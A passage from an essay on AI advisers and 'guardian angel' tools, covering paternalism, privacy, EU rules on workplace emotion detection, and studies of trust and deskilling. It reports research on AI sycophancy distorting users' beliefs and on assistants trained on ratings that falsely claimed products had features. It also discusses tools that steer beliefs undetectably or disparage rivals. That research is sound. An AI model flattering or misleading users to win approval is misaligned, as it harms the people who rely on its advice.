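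*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) cites a two-week study in which 18 users accepted identical suggestions three times as often when the moment seemed right, such as just after they had expressed frustration, as when they were in the middle of a task. The sample is small, but the finding favours waiting until the manager presses "send" over commenting while she types. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) distinguishes the event that prompts the system to check whether help is needed from the conditions under which it offers help. Pressing "send" could trigger a check every time, while a warning appeared only if, say, the email accused a close colleague of something.

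Existing email-tone checkers are much simpler than Forethought's design. According to its Chrome Web Store page, the extension *Email Sentiment Guard*, at version 1.0 in December 2025, highlights harsh passages as the user writes and shows a discreet warning before an angry or passive-aggressive email is sent. The developer listed suggested rewrites as "coming soon" and gave no accuracy figures. Because the extension analyses tone, it would presumably miss a polite email that revealed a client's secrets.

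### Nagging and paternalism

One commenter on the sketch's Effective Altruism Forum post said they more or less had a guardian angel already, because an AI model drafts their emails. The model is unlikely to write anything heated, they said, and they can give it a standing instruction to check for other mistakes. The commenter added that programmers already have one AI agent write code while others review it for bugs and security problems.

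This is a good reason not to build a separate email plugin for people who work that way. But the commenter's arrangement doesn't help someone who types an angry chat message on a phone or makes a bad trade. An AI that writes whatever its user asks for may also rewrite a furious resignation as a courteous one, which the user will regret just as much. The arrangement still includes the important function, a check before the act, and Forethought takes no strong position on which product should provide it.

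Another reader didn't want to be watched over. In *Forethought on AI for wisdom*, a thread on the Second Renaissance forum, they called the idea "nag-ware" and preferred private reflection and conversations with trusted people. They also disliked the idea of Microsoft or OpenAI's Sam Altman being in charge of it. But they were open to a trial, and admitted they had ended up using other technologies they hated at first.

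Besides annoying people, unrequested help may put them off an AI tool by threatening their self-image, an idea examined in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025). An offer to tone down someone's email, for example, implies they have lost control of themselves. Forethought recognises that guardian angels could seem paternalistic and suggests presenting them as "catching silly mistakes" rather than "enhancing human judgement".

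That description fits some warnings better than others. Nearly everyone would be glad of a warning before they sent a salary list to the whole company. Warnings about angry messages are harder to judge, because anger is sometimes justified. If the manager's colleague had been harassing her, a tool that kept suggesting a friendlier tone would be helping the colleague instead of her. It would also be making a contested judgement about how she should behave, which its modest name would obscure.

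The best answer to the charge of paternalism is to give the user control. The manager should be able to choose which kinds of mistake the software looks for, switch off the rest and override any warning without explaining why. Twitter's users could not choose whether to see prompts. Even with these controls, the software has to put the rules she set when calm ahead of her judgment when angry, and she may sometimes think afterwards that her angry judgment was right.

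### Who else is exposed

A guardian angel needs a lot of private information to work well. Forethought calls its design "privacy-first" and would keep the data on the user's device where possible. This reduces the risk of a leak from a company's servers, but some data might still leave the device. A model small enough to run on a laptop may also be less reliable than one in a data centre, so protecting privacy this way could cause more false alarms.

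On-device processing also doesn't solve the problem of other people's consent. To judge the manager's email, the software reads what her colleague wrote and builds a picture of their relationship. He never agreed to this and may not know it is happening. If she has switched on third-party alerts, a friend of hers might also learn about a quarrel the colleague thought was private.

Employers are a more immediate worry, because they often control the computers and accounts on which people write work email. A record of when an employee was tired or angry, or of which warnings she ignored, could be used against her in a performance review or a lawsuit. Erler and Müller raise a similar concern about headsets that claim to measure workers' attention, since employers might reward or punish people based on misleading readings. Keeping no records would be safest, but it would also make it harder to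 learn which warnings had been useful.

### Emotion detection at work under EU law

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's reasons, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 44* page, are that the systems are unreliable, because emotional expression varies between cultures and even within one person, and that employers have power over the people being assessed.

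The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which includes data about how a person's body looks or moves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply this to several things that a guardian angel might analyse:

| What the software analyses | What it infers | Within the workplace ban? |
|---|---|---|
| The words of a message | Anger | No |
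| The way someone types | Anger | Yes |
| Voice or facial expression | Anger | Yes |
| Typing, voice or face | Tiredness | No, because fatigue is a physical state |

Forethought lists "recent keystrokes" as an input. If that means only the text the manager typed, the ban doesn't cover a detector for angry wording. If it also includes how fast or hard she hits the keys, the ban does cover using that data to detect anger at work. The Commission reads "workplace" broadly enough to include remote and self-employed work, and it says that general monitoring of stress doesn't qualify for the medical or safety exception.

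The Commission would allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results never reach the human resources department and can't affect their assessment, promotion or working relationship. A guardian angel that showed its warnings only to the user might qualify, but the Commission's example concerns call-centre training, not an assistant that runs all day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also finds it unclear whether the ban covers moods, intentions or systems in which emotion detection is a secondary feature. A guardian angel could involve all three. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

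Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion detection from biometric data but classes it as high-risk. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* guide to the July 2026 amendments says the duties for such systems now start on 2 December 2027, while the workplace ban remains in force.

Data protection law also applies, including to software that reads only text. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken EU data protection rules by using AI to detect customers' and employees' emotions from their voices. It ordered the bank to stop this analysis.

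## Trust, dependence and the measure of good advice

Someone who takes a job on an AI's advice learns what the job is like but never what would have happened if they had turned it down, so it is hard to know whether the advice was good. Developers still need some way to measure the advice, and the easiest is to ask users what they think at the end of a conversation.

### Approval in the moment

The best evidence on this measure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their values with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

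To protect privacy, they used Clio, a system in which AI models read and summarise the conversations so that researchers don't have to. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings, which is a loose match on a four-level scale.

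The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table combines the two analyses, using the rates from Anthropic's published summary.

| What the AI could distort | Example | Severe potential | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where the harm seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
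| Beliefs | Confirming that relatives are plotting against the user | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Values | Ruling that the user must leave a partner | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Writing a message that the user sends unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm. Reflection coaches and guardian angels would often be used for these topics.

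These figures measure potential for harm, and many of the users may not have been harmed. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't tell what people did next. They studied one company's consumer product and relied on a model to judge subjective matters.

The ratings suggest that people often like advice that could harm them. Some users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". These users gave lower ratings, which is a reason to judge advice after people have acted on it. But the ratings were lower partly because the researchers treated expressions of regret as a sign that harm had happened. They also didn't compare the same person's ratings before and after acting.

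Users who acted on false beliefs still approved of the advice. Some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most kept their false beliefs, so they would probably have given the same answer a month later. Asking users again later can therefore identify advice they come to regret, but not errors they never discover. Finding those errors requires checking the advice against outside evidence.

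Claude most often distorted users' beliefs through sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Typically, a user brought a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined in newer models, but doesn't expect further reductions to solve the whole problem, since many users ask for verdicts and ready-made scripts.

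### Judging advice by its results

Training on immediate ratings can make an adviser worse. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small language models as shopping assistants for simulated customers. Each customer asked about three products, bought one or none, and rated the service. The researchers separately scored how well the purchase had served the customer:

- 0 for buying nothing
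- −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature
- for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid

When training rewarded ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose while the average purchase score fell below zero. One assistant told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one, though neither did. When customers saw a simulated result of their purchase before rating the service, both satisfaction and purchase scores rose.

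A rating at the end of a conversation is partly a prediction. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

Immediate rating = expected value of U(s, θ), with s drawn from what the user now believes

Hindsight rating = expected value of U(s, θ), with s drawn from a simulation that ignores the adviser's claims

Here, s is the state of the world, θ is the user's preferences, and U is how good that state is for someone with those preferences. An adviser can raise the immediate rating by making the user too optimistic. This doesn't raise the hindsight rating, because praising a television doesn't change whether it has an 8K screen.

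Both formulas treat θ as fixed, which is reasonable for a shopper but less so for someone talking to a coach about their life. Suppose a coach persuades a user that career success matters more than living near their parents. A year after moving, the user approves of the decision, but by values the coach helped to form. They would approve just as strongly whether the coach had helped them discover what they wanted or talked them into it.

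Recording a user's priorities before the first session would reveal any later change, but not whether the change was good, since people sometimes rightly change their minds after reflection. A developer, unlike an individual user, could also test the coach's influence by randomly assigning some people to use it and others to reflect without it. If the coach's users moved much more often towards valuing pay over family, the coach would probably be the cause.

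### Trust without feedback

People can also judge an adviser by its record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether they do. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend, so they could make it right or wrong in the first four of these discussions. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

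In the third experiment, the AI adviser always argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question. The researchers chose a question that each participant had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The table shows how many participants switched to the wrong answer.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
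| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much more on the adviser that had been right. This was sensible, but it also led two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, about 90% of participants who were unsure of their own answers followed the adviser whatever its record. Even with feedback, 61% of unsure participants in the first experiment followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row.

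Participants trusted the AI this much from the start. In the fourth experiment, it won 83% of the disagreements in their first conversations, compared with 50% for human advisers.

Most participants were psychology students, and all of them took part in a single session with no payment for accuracy. People might think harder about a career or a marriage than about a physics puzzle. But Jones and colleagues point out that life rarely provides such clear feedback. The results of career or financial advice may take years to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes, so the applicant can't tell whether the advice was at fault. Some personal disagreements never get a definite answer.

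A briefing tool could collect some feedback on its own accuracy. For example, before a user accepts a job in another city, the tool could record predictions about rent, working hours and commuting time, then prompt the user for the actual figures three months later. The user would learn whether to trust the tool's factual estimates, but not whether moving was the right choice.

AI advice seems to discourage people from admitting that they don't know, which is sometimes the right response to a hard question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 853 people in which AI advice appeared automatically. The advice reduced the share of answers in which people withheld judgment by about 33 percentage points, whether or not they had an incentive to be accurate. Accuracy fell by about 20 points without the incentive and 13 points with it.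 A tool that gives advice unasked should therefore make "find out more first" easy to choose.

### Epistemic misalignment and trust lock-in

Jones and colleagues could tell when their adviser was wrong because every question had a known answer. The developers of a life coach have no known answers to check its advice against. Forethought warns in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that this could lead to epistemic misalignment, in which a tool steers beliefs away from the truth in ways its users cannot detect.

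The process can start with a developer who wants to build something useful. A forecasting tool can be trained on real outcomes, but it is much harder to score whether an explanation clarifies a problem or merely feels satisfying. If the developer uses people's reactions as the score, training may reward persuasive explanations over true ones. An AI coach trained this way might learn to give users neat stories about their childhoods because such stories feel like insights. An AI judge would be cheaper than human raters, but its subtle errors could pass into the tool and grow as developers use each system to train the next.

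Trust lock-in is lasting reliance on a tool that won early trust without deserving it. People adopt tools they trust, and they tend to trust tools that many others have adopted. A popular tool may also recommend itself and disparage its rivals. Somebody could exploit this, but Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre product arrives early and stays in place for commercial reasons. The high initial trust that Jones and colleagues found would make lock-in easier. Switching would be especially hard for someone whose coach had built up a profile of them over several years, unless they could take the profile to a competitor.

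Forethought proposes three remedies:

- open tools that outsiders can audit, with records that help to settle disputes about which tools deserve trust
- public evaluations, which organisations with less money could run on tools built by richer ones
- development by organisations whose incentives favour the public good over engagement, profit or political influence

Public evaluations would provide some of the feedback that individual users lack. They should work best for factual claims and forecasts, because evaluators of life advice, like developers, have no correct answers to check it against. Forethought admits it doesn't have a clear picture of how to solve epistemic misalignment.

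Personal advice is also hard to audit because it is private. Auditors can test a coach on invented users, but they may miss what happens after a real person has used it for months. Clio shows that software can find harmful patterns without researchers reading people's conversations. But the company using Clio was studying its own product, and an outside auditor would need similar access.

Few builders have both ample funding and good incentives, as Forethought concedes. It suggests having richer companies build the tools and organisations with better incentives evaluate them. This works only if a bad evaluation drives customers away. Forethought doesn't want careful builders to hold back for fear of causing lock-in, because some other tool would then gain the early advantage.

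People might distrust even a fair tool. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, a reader worried that half of the tool's intended users would think it had a left-wing bias and the other half a right-wing one. The reader suggested building a separate model with fully public training data. Experts could then check it for bias, but most users would still have to trust the experts.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for AI systems that demonstrate competence, let people show when they are wrong, and let people trace where information came from. A briefing tool could do part of this by linking each factual claim to its source, though the links wouldn't reveal what the brief had left out.

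### What people can do once the help is gone

An adviser can give good advice and still leave its users less able to manage alone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse in an exam without AI.

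Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the larger fractions experiment, one group could ask GPT-5 for help with 11 problems. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for the control group.

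How people had used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had access to it:

| Use of AI during practice | Problems solved without it | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no access | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the AI, so these differences may partly reflect the kind of person who asks for answers. But the groups had scored about the same on a short test beforehand, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who requested help did worse once it was removed, and their later skill depended more on how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

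None of these experiments tested personal judgment. Losing a skill also doesn't always matter, and Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They consider the loss harmful when people need the skill to see their situation accurately, recognise what they value or act on those values. By that standard, it would be harmful to lose the ability to notice one's own anger, but not to forget how to compare removal firms. Forethought adds that weaker critical reasoning would worsen the other risks it identifies, presumably because dependent users would be less likely to notice a misleading tool.

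Developers could measure dependence by switching a tool off for a few weeks and comparing its users' decisions with those of people who never had it. They could also try to prevent it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested short reports listing what people had asked the AI to do and which parts they had worked out themselves. A bar showed who had done the work, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". This feedback reduced how much thinking people handed over. A reflection coach could show its users a similar report after a hard decision.

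### Too little trust

People can also ignore an adviser that deserves their trust. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants making a series of personal finance decisions gradually disengaged from an AI adviser, even though its advice was always appropriate, because evaluating each piece of advice took effort. An AI that stayed silent on some decisions reduced that effort and helped keep participants engaged, though responses varied. A guardian angel could therefore lose users even if it never raised a false alarm.

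Others refuse help from the start. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that people declined to use any AI adviser 27% of the time when the AI would draft advice to friends. When people moved from reading advice to choosing advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards advisers whose recommendations matched their own values. This is a poor way to find an adviser who will point out a mistake, though it may be a sensible way to choose someone to act on one's behalf.

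The people who most need a reflection coach, including the powerful decision-makers who worry Forethought, are harder to reach because they are reluctant to use one. Forethought explains this reluctance by saying that people have to be somewhat open to change before they will begin to reflect, and many of those who would gain most have fixed beliefs.

"Angels-on-the-Shoulder" proposes starting where demand is already high, which could include finance, law and healthcare. Finance looks like a good choice because users often find out quickly that a trade was a mistake, so they can learn which warnings to take seriously. But a company's good record on trades would be weak evidence that its coach gives good advice on a divorce. And because the early customers would already want help, their uptake wouldn't show whether reluctant people would accept it.

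The other part of the plan is to build the tools into existing software. This should increase use, since participants in the logic-puzzle experiment asked for more help when each request cost them less, but it could increase dependence for the same reason. The companies that own the software may also have the incentives Forethought wants to avoid, and a tool that is on by default can become established before anyone has shown that it works.

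Neither approach does much to reach a minister or chief executive who sees no need for advice. Their staff might use a briefing tool, and their organisation could require an independent check before certain decisions. Such a rule would have to stop the leader from choosing an adviser that always agrees, and in many organisations the leader would have to approve it.
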